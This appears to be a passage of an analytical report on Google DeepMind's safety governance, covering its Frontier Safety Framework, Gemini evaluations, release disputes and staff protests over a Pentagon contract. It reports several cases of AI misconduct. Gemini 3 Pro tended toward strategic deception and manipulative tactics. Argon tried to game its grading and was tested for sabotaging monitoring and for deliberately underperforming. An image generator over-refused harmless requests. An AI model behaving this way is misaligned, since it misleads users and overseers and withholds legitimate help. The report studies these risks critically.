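The framework assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", presumably Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, without naming an office or a person. Google DeepMind puts full test results in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards, which describe each model's abilities and limits. The framework sets no deadline for publishing either. Google also aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses a serious danger to the public that its protections have not addressed.

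### What each version changed

Before the merger, DeepMind had an internal review committee but no public rules of this kind. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the four dangers covered by the original framework: models acting autonomously, biological weapons, cyberattacks, and faster AI research. Google published the framework in May 2024, days before Google and other companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Rules like these were becoming normal across the industry, so the merger probably was not the main reason for them.

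| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | Critical capability levels for four dangers |
| 2 | February 2025 | Adds models that deceive their developers; clearer expectations for protections |
| 3 | September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation; narrower definitions of critical levels |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Adds tracked levels; recommends stronger security against misuse |

Version 2 was probably the most important revision. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes the revision's rules for detecting and monitoring deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developers'. Shah and Farquhar write that Google was the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a framework. They distinguish misalignment from the danger of AI doing research on its own, because a model could automate a lot of research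 without having the aim of undermining anyone.

In version 3, Google also redefined its critical levels, saying it had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 partly makes up for this by adding tracked levels for less severe harm. For example, a model that could help with a weapon causing significant but not severe harm can now trigger formal requirements before it reaches the critical level.

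Version 3.1 also changed how Google treats models that resist human control. The previous version had two exploratory critical levels for this. A model would reach the first if it could learn enough about its situation, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control. It would reach the second if Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs. Version 3.1 made the first a tracked level with almost the same definition and has no direct equivalent of the second.

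Google had never attached explicit rules for accepting risk to the two older levels, so this change is less of a downgrade than it appears. A model that reaches the new tracked level must undergo regular risk assessments, which also cover risky uses inside Google. The rules are therefore stricter for models likely to arrive soon, but Google has dropped a specific warning sign for a more dangerous future model. The critical levels for AI research may partly replace that sign, since a model that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams would need very strong protections whatever its aims.

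Google recommends the new security standard but can accept weaker security if it at least matches what other companies apply to similar models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, is therefore a bit too generous in presenting the standard as a commitment.

### A worked example: Gemini 3 Pro and cyberattacks

In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". To define the danger more concretely, Google's researchers and outside specialists studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. They estimated what each stage had cost the attackers and how much AI might reduce that cost.

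Google then gave Gemini 3 Pro hacking challenges that tested individual skills, such as writing a program to exploit a known flaw, and concentrated on the 12 hardest. Gemini could run commands, write code and search the web. It had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

This is a generous way to score a model. If Gemini had a 2% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

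1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Generous scoring is appropriate in a safety test because an attacker can also keep trying. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It used an unintended shortcut on two of them, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved both without it and counted them. The result put the model above the alert threshold.

Google had expected these challenges to become too easy for its models, so it had prepared 13 harder ones that simulated complete attacks. Gemini might have to explore a network, break into one machine, then find and break into others. It could not complete any of them. Google's experts concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, and Google judged it acceptable to release with its existing protections against cyberattacks in place.

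The decision was reasonable but depended on a difficult judgment. The critical level concerns how much a model helps attackers, and a model can help them without completing a whole attack by itself. A skilled criminal could use Gemini for the 11 kinds of task it can do and do the rest themselves. Google's cost estimates address this possibility, but its definition of the critical level does not specify how much of a saving is too much.

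The alert has also become less informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached it, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms and policies. Google needs the harder challenges to tell how much closer each new model is to the critical level.

### Warnings that did not stop the release

Gemini 3 Pro reached no critical level for the other dangers either, but outside testers found that it had a substantial tendency toward strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this might occasionally affect people using Gemini as an agent, but thought severe harm very unlikely because Gemini was not good enough at avoiding detection. It solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven that tested whether it understood its situation.

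This finding counted for little under Google's rules because they mainly cover what a model can do, and a model that is bad at deceiving people may fall below every threshold. Focusing on capability makes some sense for preventing catastrophes. But if developers leave a tendency to deceive in place because the model is still bad at it, they may find it harder to remove from a more capable successor, and they might learn less from later tests if that successor hides the tendency.

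In manipulation tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when it was told only to help a simulated user make a decision. Google found no sign that the newer model was better at changing people's minds, and its results were well below the alert threshold. Google promised to keep monitoring this behavior and look for further protections.

The weapons tests are harder to interpret because Google had changed the rules between models. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold, and Google at first could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Google's policy is to apply protections in such cases. After further analysis, Google concluded that Deep Think was below the critical level.

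Gemini 3 Pro then did significantly better on one set of biology questions, but it did not reach the alert threshold under the revised framework. Google said the new rules were better calibrated to real harm. It had some evidence for its view of Gemini 3 Pro. Experts who tried to extract help with weapons found that the model mostly saved time gathering public information, and that its answers lacked the detail a less skilled attacker would need. Google kept its protections in place as a precaution. Because the alert threshold changed, readers cannot directly compare the two models' results against it.

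Outsiders had tested a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google also ran its full set of weapons tests on an earlier version. Google then checked that the final model's abilities had not changed materially and ran a few more weapons tests. Otherwise, Google would have to finish a model and then wait while every group of testers started again. However, some of the tests could miss late changes to the model's behavior, as opposed to its abilities.

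### The image generator in 2024

The best-known failure in a Gemini release happened before Google had the framework, which would not have covered that kind of danger. In February 2024, Google added a tool to the Gemini app for creating pictures of people. Users soon found that it drew people of color as German soldiers from the Second World War and as American founding fathers. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, about three weeks after the launch, Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people.

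Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive then responsible for the app, explained that Google had tuned it to show a range of people, so that requests for a picture of a football player, for example, would not always produce someone of the same ethnicity. Google had not accounted for requests where showing a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

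The fault therefore came from an attempt to fix a real problem that ethics researchers had studied for years. Google had evidently thought about bias but had not tested the fix well enough on historical subjects. Pichai told staff the results were unacceptable and promised better launch processes and more thorough testing. Hassabis said Google hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks, but it returned about six months later, initially for paying users.

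Google clearly withdrew part of a product here because of how a model behaved, but only after a public scandal. A safety team could have spared the company a lot of embarrassment by finding the problem in January. It is unclear whether anyone did find it and was overruled.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), written by Google researchers including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, popularized model cards. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models and their safety tests. But it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It published the card about three weeks later, after it had made the model available to users of its free app.

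In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert at the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, found Google's safety report on the model "meager" and "worrisome". He saw it as part of a race to the bottom as companies hurried their models to market.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, had told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card when the model was ready for its full launch. If Google had run the tests, only the report was late, but outsiders could not check this during those three weeks. The word "experimental" also meant little to the millions of people who could already use the model.

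The details missing from Gemini 2.5 Pro's release mattered because Google later identified it as the first model to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The May update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that Google would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. The series became generally available in June, about 12 weeks after the first release.

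In an open letter in August 2025, 60 British lawmakers from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, organized the letter. Its background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, argued that the release broke promises to governments and the public. The lawmakers wanted Google to publish its safety evaluations on a clear timetable and to say which governments and outside groups had tested each model, and when.

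Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. But it told Time magazine that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. The institute's findings therefore could not have influenced the decision to release the model, though they could still have led Google to change it later.

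Whether Google broke its commitments depends on how one reads them. They required companies to be open about how they assessed risks but set no deadline for publishing a model card. The lawmakers had a stronger case that Google went against the purpose of the commitments, since a safety report is much less useful once millions of people have the model. Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro, publishing its framework report in the month of the release, which suggests that criticism can speed up publication.

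### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause in AI development, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety for its AI Safety Index. Google DeepMind's grade improved over the first three editions, but Anthropic's was higher each time.

| Edition | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D+ | D+ | C |
| July 2025 | C− | C | C+ |
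| December 2025 | C | C+ | C+ |

The July 2025 grade came after the late model card, and the December grade came after version 3 of the framework and the Gemini 3 Pro report. The new framework and report may have helped, but the institute also changed its criteria between editions, so a small rise does not prove that Google had become safer. The experts depend heavily on what companies publish or choose to tell them, so a company could improve its grade by describing existing work better and would get little credit for good work it kept secret.

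The grades are more useful for comparing companies in the same edition. They suggest that Google DeepMind was not the leader its pre-merger reputation might have led people to expect. The standard was also low, with no company scoring above a D in July 2025 for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control.

### The restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new flagship model on 30 September 2026, but Google did not release it to the public because of what hackers might do with it. A vetted group of cybersecurity experts got access first. Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google also volunteered to give the US government early access.

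Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that the experts got access through Google's Fairwind Program, without the usual restrictions on hacking tasks. Those restrictions can hinder defenders, whose requests resemble attackers'. Google said Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals around the world use. Early access might help defenders fix such flaws before attackers find them.

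*Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get access next. Google had not confirmed a date for everyone else. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could now use the model.

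The restriction had lasted 13 days, a short time to repair software that hospitals depend on and far less than the 90 days Google normally allows for fixing a flaw. But the public did not get the defenders' unrestricted access, so attackers would also have to get past Argon's protections. Google may have had other reasons for a gradual release. Calling a model too powerful for immediate release is good advertising, and a company short of computing power might serve paying customers first.

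Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October. It is more than 90 pages long, several times the length of the Gemini 3 Pro report, and covers some subjects in more depth. For example, the researchers considered whether Argon had recognized the weapons tests as tests or deliberately done badly on them. They also tested how well Argon's protections resisted jailbreaks and assessed the overall risk of people losing control of the model.

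Google found that AI was automating parts of its AI research but had not significantly sped up the whole process. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. These findings are relevant to the critical levels for AI research, but outsiders can't easily check a company's judgment of its own progress. Dragan and Popa reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, but that it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. The sabotage result is reassuring only to the extent that Argon did not recognize the tests as tests.

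Independent testers examined Argon for all three kinds of misuse, and Google included sections on their work in its report. If the testers published their own review, they could disagree with Google's interpretation and decide which results the public needs to see. Most of what is known about Argon's safety comes from Google, although the length of the report gives critics much more material than they had for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

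### Delays for safety and delays for other reasons

Argon is the clearest public case of a safety concern changing when people could use a Gemini model. Google restricted it before the general release, citing the danger of misuse. However, the company has not said that a safety team asked for a delay against the wishes of Gemini's leaders. The restriction may have been an agreed part of the launch plan for months.

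The delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro in summer 2026 had technical causes, so they are not evidence of caution. A company that cannot get its model to work well enough will postpone it whether or not it cares about safety. Such a delay might give testers extra time but could also increase the pressure on them once the model is ready.

The small number of known safety delays can be explained without assuming that Google ignored safety findings. Google's published results put Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro below the critical levels, so its rules gave it no reason to delay them. Safety teams can also influence a model long before its release, as with the early preparation for probes, and this influence would not appear in a record of delayed launches.

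A less favorable explanation is that the people who want to release a model also help decide when a danger is serious enough to stop them. A stronger test of the process would be a model that clearly reached a critical level, lacked adequate protections, and was already late, because Google would have to either delay it further or release it without those protections. To judge the result, outsiders would need to know what the testers recommended as well as what Google did.

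## Staff objections and departures

When a company decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable, its employees may be the only people who know enough to object, whether by complaining internally, organizing with colleagues or resigning. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees successfully petitioned against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026).

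The largest known staff dispute at Google DeepMind since the merger has also been about military use. The dispute is only partly about AI safety, but it tested whether employees could hold the company to a promise.

### The weapons pledge

The AI Principles that Google adopted in 2018 listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract that year because of the principles. Hassabis, Legg, Dean and DeepMind itself also signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

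On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles that dropped the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. In the fullest account of what followed, Alex Turner, a safety researcher who later resigned, writes that Hassabis told staff the principles had not changed and that Google still judged whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner objects that people commit to principles in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of them later.

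Hassabis argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. That is a reasonable argument for some military work, such as missile defense, but it doesn't explain why Google had to give up every specific limit. The change also made it harder for staff to object. Under the old list of limits, an employee could point to a sentence and say that a contract broke it. Now an employee has to argue that the contract does more harm than good, which requires knowing what the customer will do with the technology, and that is secret if the work is classified.

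### The Pentagon agreement

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts allowing any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to supply models for classified work. Google therefore had to consider what the government might do to it if it refused, as well as the revenue it would lose.

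In late April, more than 580 Google employees, including 20 directors and vice presidents, signed an open letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. The number later passed 600. More than 100 DeepMind employees signed a separate internal letter demanding that nobody use the lab's research or models to develop weapons or choose targets autonomously.

Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* noted that the news came out hours after the open letter. The letter therefore probably came too late to affect the terms.

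The contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). An anonymous source quoted in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* said the two sides had agreed that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the source said Google had no veto over how the government used it. If this is right, the Pentagon decides what counts as appropriate, and the limit on surveillance does not protect people outside the United States. Outsiders cannot check the full terms because they are classified.

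Google said in a statement that it was proud to join other leading AI laboratories and technology companies in supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). It also told the New York Times that it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, defended the Pentagon contract to employees (Miller, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, 2026). Walker's division took over the AI responsibility team that September.

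A defender of the deal could also argue that a refusal by Google would have barely changed what the military could do, because the Pentagon already had models from OpenAI and xAI. That argument has the same weakness as the reasoning about rivals' models in Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Google does sometimes turn down military work. Turner acknowledges that the company stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

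The agreement also raises a problem for alignment research. Turner expects Google's argument that future models are safe to depend heavily on people reading their chains of thought for signs of deception. Google's staff cannot do this on a secret network with no connection to the company, and the military may have nobody trained to do it. Google told Bloomberg that the Pentagon would get API access, which lets its software send requests to the model. Turner guesses, however, that the model will run on servers inside the military's own data centers, where Google could not monitor those requests. If so, some of the protections that safety researchers built for Gemini may not work in one of the places where a failure could do the most damage.

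### Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner had tried for two months to prevent the agreement. In February he posted a message in the lab's discussion channel urging colleagues to support Anthropic, and more than 125 people reacted with a heart. He then organized a petition asking Jeff Dean to oppose a deal without limits, which about 250 people signed within a day or two. In March, Dean and others from Google DeepMind signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner counted 18 signatories from Google DeepMind, but it is unclear whether that number includes Dean.

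The New York Times reported that the brief made some officials more reluctant to rely on Google because they feared the company might back out of a contract, as it had in 2018. The staff may therefore have delayed the agreement.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for overseeing such contracts. Google's chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to review them and give advice, with two seats for Google Cloud, which sells to the government. The body could delay a contract by no more than ten days. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to all of the company's AI employees would disclose that they had done so. Turner said that experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal.

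On 1 April Turner sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate it. Turner writes that they never did, and that their staff told him he would not hear back for months. Other senior managers had assured him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought it would, but could not persuade them.

This is only Turner's side of the story, and he allows that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about. He also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, leaving Google no option but to walk away. Still, he had to find out for himself which executives might read his proposal. An employee with less confidence or time would probably have given up much earlier.

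### The union in London

After the agreement, some of the London staff turned to unions to get more formal power. In May, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognize them as representatives of about 1,000 Google DeepMind employees. The organizers wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and the right for researchers to refuse projects on moral grounds.

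The Next Web reported that the laboratory's British workers had voted 98% in favor of a union. Probably only existing union members voted, since Fortune (2026) reported that there had been no vote among employees in general. Google said the same when it answered the request.

On 20 May Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the public body that mediates workplace disputes in Britain. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a spokesperson described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". British law requires employers to negotiate only on those subjects with a union that wins recognition through the official process. Even if the unions win, Google could probably refuse to bargain over military contracts, although it might find a recognized union harder to ignore.

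The talks produced no agreement. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relayed a report by WIRED. John Chadfield of the CWU said management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a box-ticking exercise. Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. Its reference to both sides is reasonable, since nobody yet knows how many staff want a union.

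*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that two anonymous organizers hoped more than half of the 1,200 people in the London office would vote in the union ballot. The ballot had not taken place when Steinhorn wrote on 1 December. The unions will win if more people vote yes than no. Some safety researchers may not be eligible, because WIRED described the eligible staff as people in product-focused roles.

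Google has been more accommodating toward Prospect, another union. In November it agreed to let Prospect recruit in its British offices, though only after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

### Trust and formal oversight

Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he was "incredibly ashamed" of the Pentagon agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. He was still at the laboratory when Turner published his account. In his essay *Trust is not Governance*, Kirsch argued that trusting good leaders cannot replace formal oversight of what they do.

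Turner independently reached the same conclusion. A leader who negotiates in private faces the same pressure as a board would, and also has shares in the company, friends among its executives, and a self-image that depends on staying. Staff cannot see what the leader asked for or gave up. A formal body may also be overruled, but if the rules require disclosure, people at least find out that it happened.

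The best reply comes from Hassabis, who spent years trying to win DeepMind a more independent structure. By Turner's account, he came to believe that a governance board would probably fail when faced with a hard decision, and that mutual trust and a say in decisions mattered more. A good deal of evidence supports his view. The ethics board that Google promised in 2014 never became public, and its 2019 advisory council lasted about a week. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back in charge within days. A respected leader can also raise a problem before it would reach any board, and if that leader resigns in protest, the next one may care less.

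But a say in decisions is useful only while the right person has it. Hassabis stopped running the laboratory in August 2026, and employees who had relied on his judgment could not trust his successor in the same way. A written rule would have stayed in force after the change, at least until somebody publicly repealed it.

Turner thinks the Pentagon agreement shows how little Hassabis's position achieved, since its reported limits were weaker than OpenAI's. This is some evidence, but Google might have accepted even worse terms without him, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it would have. That uncertainty supports Kirsch's view, because staff cannot check whether their trust is justified.

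Hassabis supports some forms of formal oversight. In July 2026 he proposed an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Google would find it harder to dissolve an outside regulator than an internal board, but the regulator would belong to the same government that had demanded unrestricted military use.

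### Who left, and why

Turner resigned after the agreement, saying he could no longer do any work for the company. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his reasons, which makes his explanation more credible than that of someone who leaves for a large pay rise. But he had been thinking about leaving since February, when he realized that Google would probably sign, and he thinks he would otherwise have stayed only a few more months, so the agreement may have affected the timing of his departure more than the decision to leave.

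At least two other people at Google resigned over military work, though neither did alignment research. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, called his decision "unavoidable" in a farewell note that Business Insider obtained for *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). He also accused managers of quietly abandoning the company's climate goals because of the energy its AI models use.

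Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined the laboratory in 2023 to work on electricity grids, resigned in October. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli governments. She had stopped working the day after the Pentagon agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday. Her resignation letter also criticized the race to deploy AI agents, which she expected to do more harm than good. This criticism is closer to the concern about product pressure, but she resigned mainly over military work.

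Geoffrey Irving, who had led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team, joined Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and became its chief scientist. Google DeepMind lost one of its most experienced alignment researchers, but he now helps lead a government body that tests Gemini and its competitors. His move is weak evidence of discontent, since few employers could have offered him similar work before the government created the institute in 2023.

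Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had worked at Google Brain, left Google within days of the merger so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the company's interests. He said at the time that Google had acted responsibly, and the timing alone does not show that he left because of the merger. The reason for Dean's departure in August 2026 is also unclear. Turner praised him for honoring his pledge on autonomous weapons, but acknowledged that no public information connected his departure to the Pentagon agreement.

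Competition for researchers explains many other departures. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described two from June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left for OpenAI, and two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion in a deal that brought in Shazeer and part of his start-up's team. Safety researchers also have valuable skills, so a rival's offer may matter to them as much as any disagreement with Google.

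Reporters notice resignations far more than new appointments. If a safety team of 40 loses 10% of its members each year, about 14 people will leave between April 2023 and late 2026 even if nothing is wrong. The team can still grow over that time, as Google DeepMind's did until at least August 2024. Showing that the merger drove safety researchers away would require evidence that they left at a higher rate than before, or than at other laboratories, and Google has not published the figures.

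Public statements could also understate the discontent. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that London employees were increasingly frustrated with legally binding limits on what they could say. People who leave with a grievance may be unable to describe it publicly, and those who can may be unusually willing to take risks.

Most of the reasons staff have given for objecting or leaving concern whom Google sells to, rather than Gemini deadlines. A researcher can object to a weapons contract without objecting to the time or computing power available for safety tests. The main exception is Nicholas Carlini, who left over the conditions for publishing security and privacy research, a year before the Pentagon agreement.

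## How much of the change the merger explains

Measuring the merger's effect on DeepMind's safety research would require knowing how that research would have developed if DeepMind had stayed separate. A comparison of the laboratory in 2022 and 2026 would mix the merger's effects with those of ChatGPT, far more capable models and a change of leadership, all of which came in between.

Economists often handle this problem by finding a similar organization that did not go through the event and comparing how the two changed. For the size of a safety team, the calculation would be

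effect of the merger = growth of DeepMind's team / growth of a similar team elsewhere.

DeepMind's AGI safety team grew by a factor of about 1.9 between the start of 2023 and August 2024. If a similar team at an unmerged laboratory grew by a factor of 1.5 over the same period, the merger would seem to have left DeepMind's team about 27% larger than it would otherwise have been. If the other team grew by a factor of 2.5, the merger would seem to have left DeepMind's team 24% smaller, even though it nearly doubled.

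### What a separate DeepMind would have looked like

DeepMind would probably have changed after 2021 even without the merger. Google had already refused to give it more independence, and DeepMind and Google Brain both wanted to build very large language models. Hassabis later said that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects, according to Fortune (2026).

Google Brain and DeepMind had also started working together before they merged. The Decoder's *Gemini* relayed a report by The Information that they were jointly building a competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4, using tens of thousands of Google's own AI chips. They had begun within the previous few weeks, after Bard failed to keep up with ChatGPT. Ynetnews' *AI wars* described this as a reconciliation after years of hostility and disagreements, mostly about ethical oversight. Each lab had wanted its own rival to GPT-4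 and realized how much computing power that would take.

Without the merger, DeepMind and Brain would therefore most likely have remained separate laboratories and built Gemini together. DeepMind's safety researchers would have faced many of the same deadlines, and in that case the merger changed less than its critics and supporters tend to assume. Google might instead have given most of its chips to Brain. DeepMind's safety team would then have had fewer product launches to handle, but it would have had to study smaller models or ask a rival group for access to a larger one. It might have done more theory, and it would have found it much harder to get a monitor added to Gemini.

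Hassabis had reason to defend the merger, since it put him in charge of the merged unit, but the reports from before April 2023 support what he said about computing power. Google's leaders may also have decided to merge the laboratories before the joint work began. In that case, the early work on Gemini was the merger's first stage, and treating it as a separate cause would understate the merger's effect.

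### Looser review before April 2023

Google was cautious about releasing generative AI until ChatGPT appeared. BTW Media reported that Google's Responsible Innovation team had stopped the release of image generators and voice-synthesis programs that people could have used to make deepfakes. In a November 2022 interview published in Fortune (2023), four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google vice president of research Zoubin Ghahramani said that letting people mass-produce such material without controls would not be responsible "at this stage".

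By December, Google's leaders were willing to take more risk. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. The workers said leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. In December, Jen Gennai told the Responsible Innovation team that it might have to compromise. Google scores products on several measures before launch. Products still needed a perfect score for child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness, which at Google meant reducing bias.

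In January 2023 the New York Times described a Google presentation about a fast-track review called the "Green Lane". Google wanted the staff who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve products faster, and AI developers to do some of their own reviews. It would also "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted.

Bard was the first big test of this approach. Among the employees who tried it before launch, one found that a pilot who followed its landing instructions would often crash, and another wrote that its scuba-diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation saying Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

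Bloomberg's sources said Gennai overruled the evaluation. Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. On either account, Google's reviewers found serious risks and the company launched Bard a month before the merger. The launch may still have been defensible, since some employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

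This is strong evidence that the merger did not create the product pressure at Google, but weaker evidence about DeepMind, which did not build Bard. Competition with OpenAI explains why Google was in a hurry, but not how that pressure reached the researchers in London. In a January 2023 interview with Time magazine, Hassabis urged other AI developers to be more careful. Three months later he was in charge of building Google's answer to GPT-4. The merger gave him that job, though the joint Gemini project might have put him in a similar position anyway.

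Google's rule of putting products before papers also predates the merger. According to the Washington Post report relayed in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, Jeff Dean announced the rule in February 2023 to a department that he had until then run like a university and that had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. OpenAI was also restricting what it published, as Fox Business reported, so a company could become more secretive without a merger.

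However, DeepMind's researchers did not report to Dean in February 2023, and the stricter vetting at Google DeepMind became public only in April 2025. Before 2023, DeepMind's researchers had no flagship product that their papers could make look bad. Competition probably caused the secrecy, and joining the Gemini project made more of the researchers' work commercially sensitive.

### Better models and a larger field

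Alignment researchers would have moved toward large language models even without the merger. Debate needs AI systems that can argue in words. Chain-of-thought monitoring needs a model that writes out its reasoning, which a program that only moves around a grid doesn't do. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack is not very informative if the model can't write working code. As models gained these abilities, researchers at every large AI company could try methods that had been mostly theoretical.

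DeepMind began turning to language models before the merger, so improvements in the models are a good explanation for the safety team's shift to studying them. They don't fully explain why the team now works so much on Gemini. Researchers can learn a lot about interpretability from a small open model, as the team's test of sparse autoencoders showed. But adding probes to Gemini or comparing the stages of its training requires access to its weights and help from its developers. The merger probably contributed most to this kind of work.

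Even here, the merger alone was not enough, since in August 2024 the AGI Safety and Alignment Team still left the training of then-current Gemini models to others.

The field of AI safety was growing, and DeepMind, which already had well-known safety researchers, would probably have hired more even without the merger. In early 2023 the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, said that researchers building AI outnumbered those working on its safety by 30 to 1, Insurance Journal reported. ChatGPT had made the subject seem urgent to many people who had never considered working on it. Britain and the United States both announced government AI safety institutes that November, and Anthropic was expanding quickly. There is no reliable yearly count of safety researchers across the field, so it is unclear whether DeepMind's team grew faster than the field.

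### Decisions by Google's leaders

Several of the changes that most worried staff came from decisions Google's leaders made one to three years after the merger. It is difficult to say whether the merger led to these decisions or whether Google would have made them anyway.

The transfers of April 2024, including those of the responsible AI staff, look like delayed effects of the merger. Pichai told staff in a note that the moves continued the company's work to simplify its structure, and he gave the merger as an example of that work (Google).

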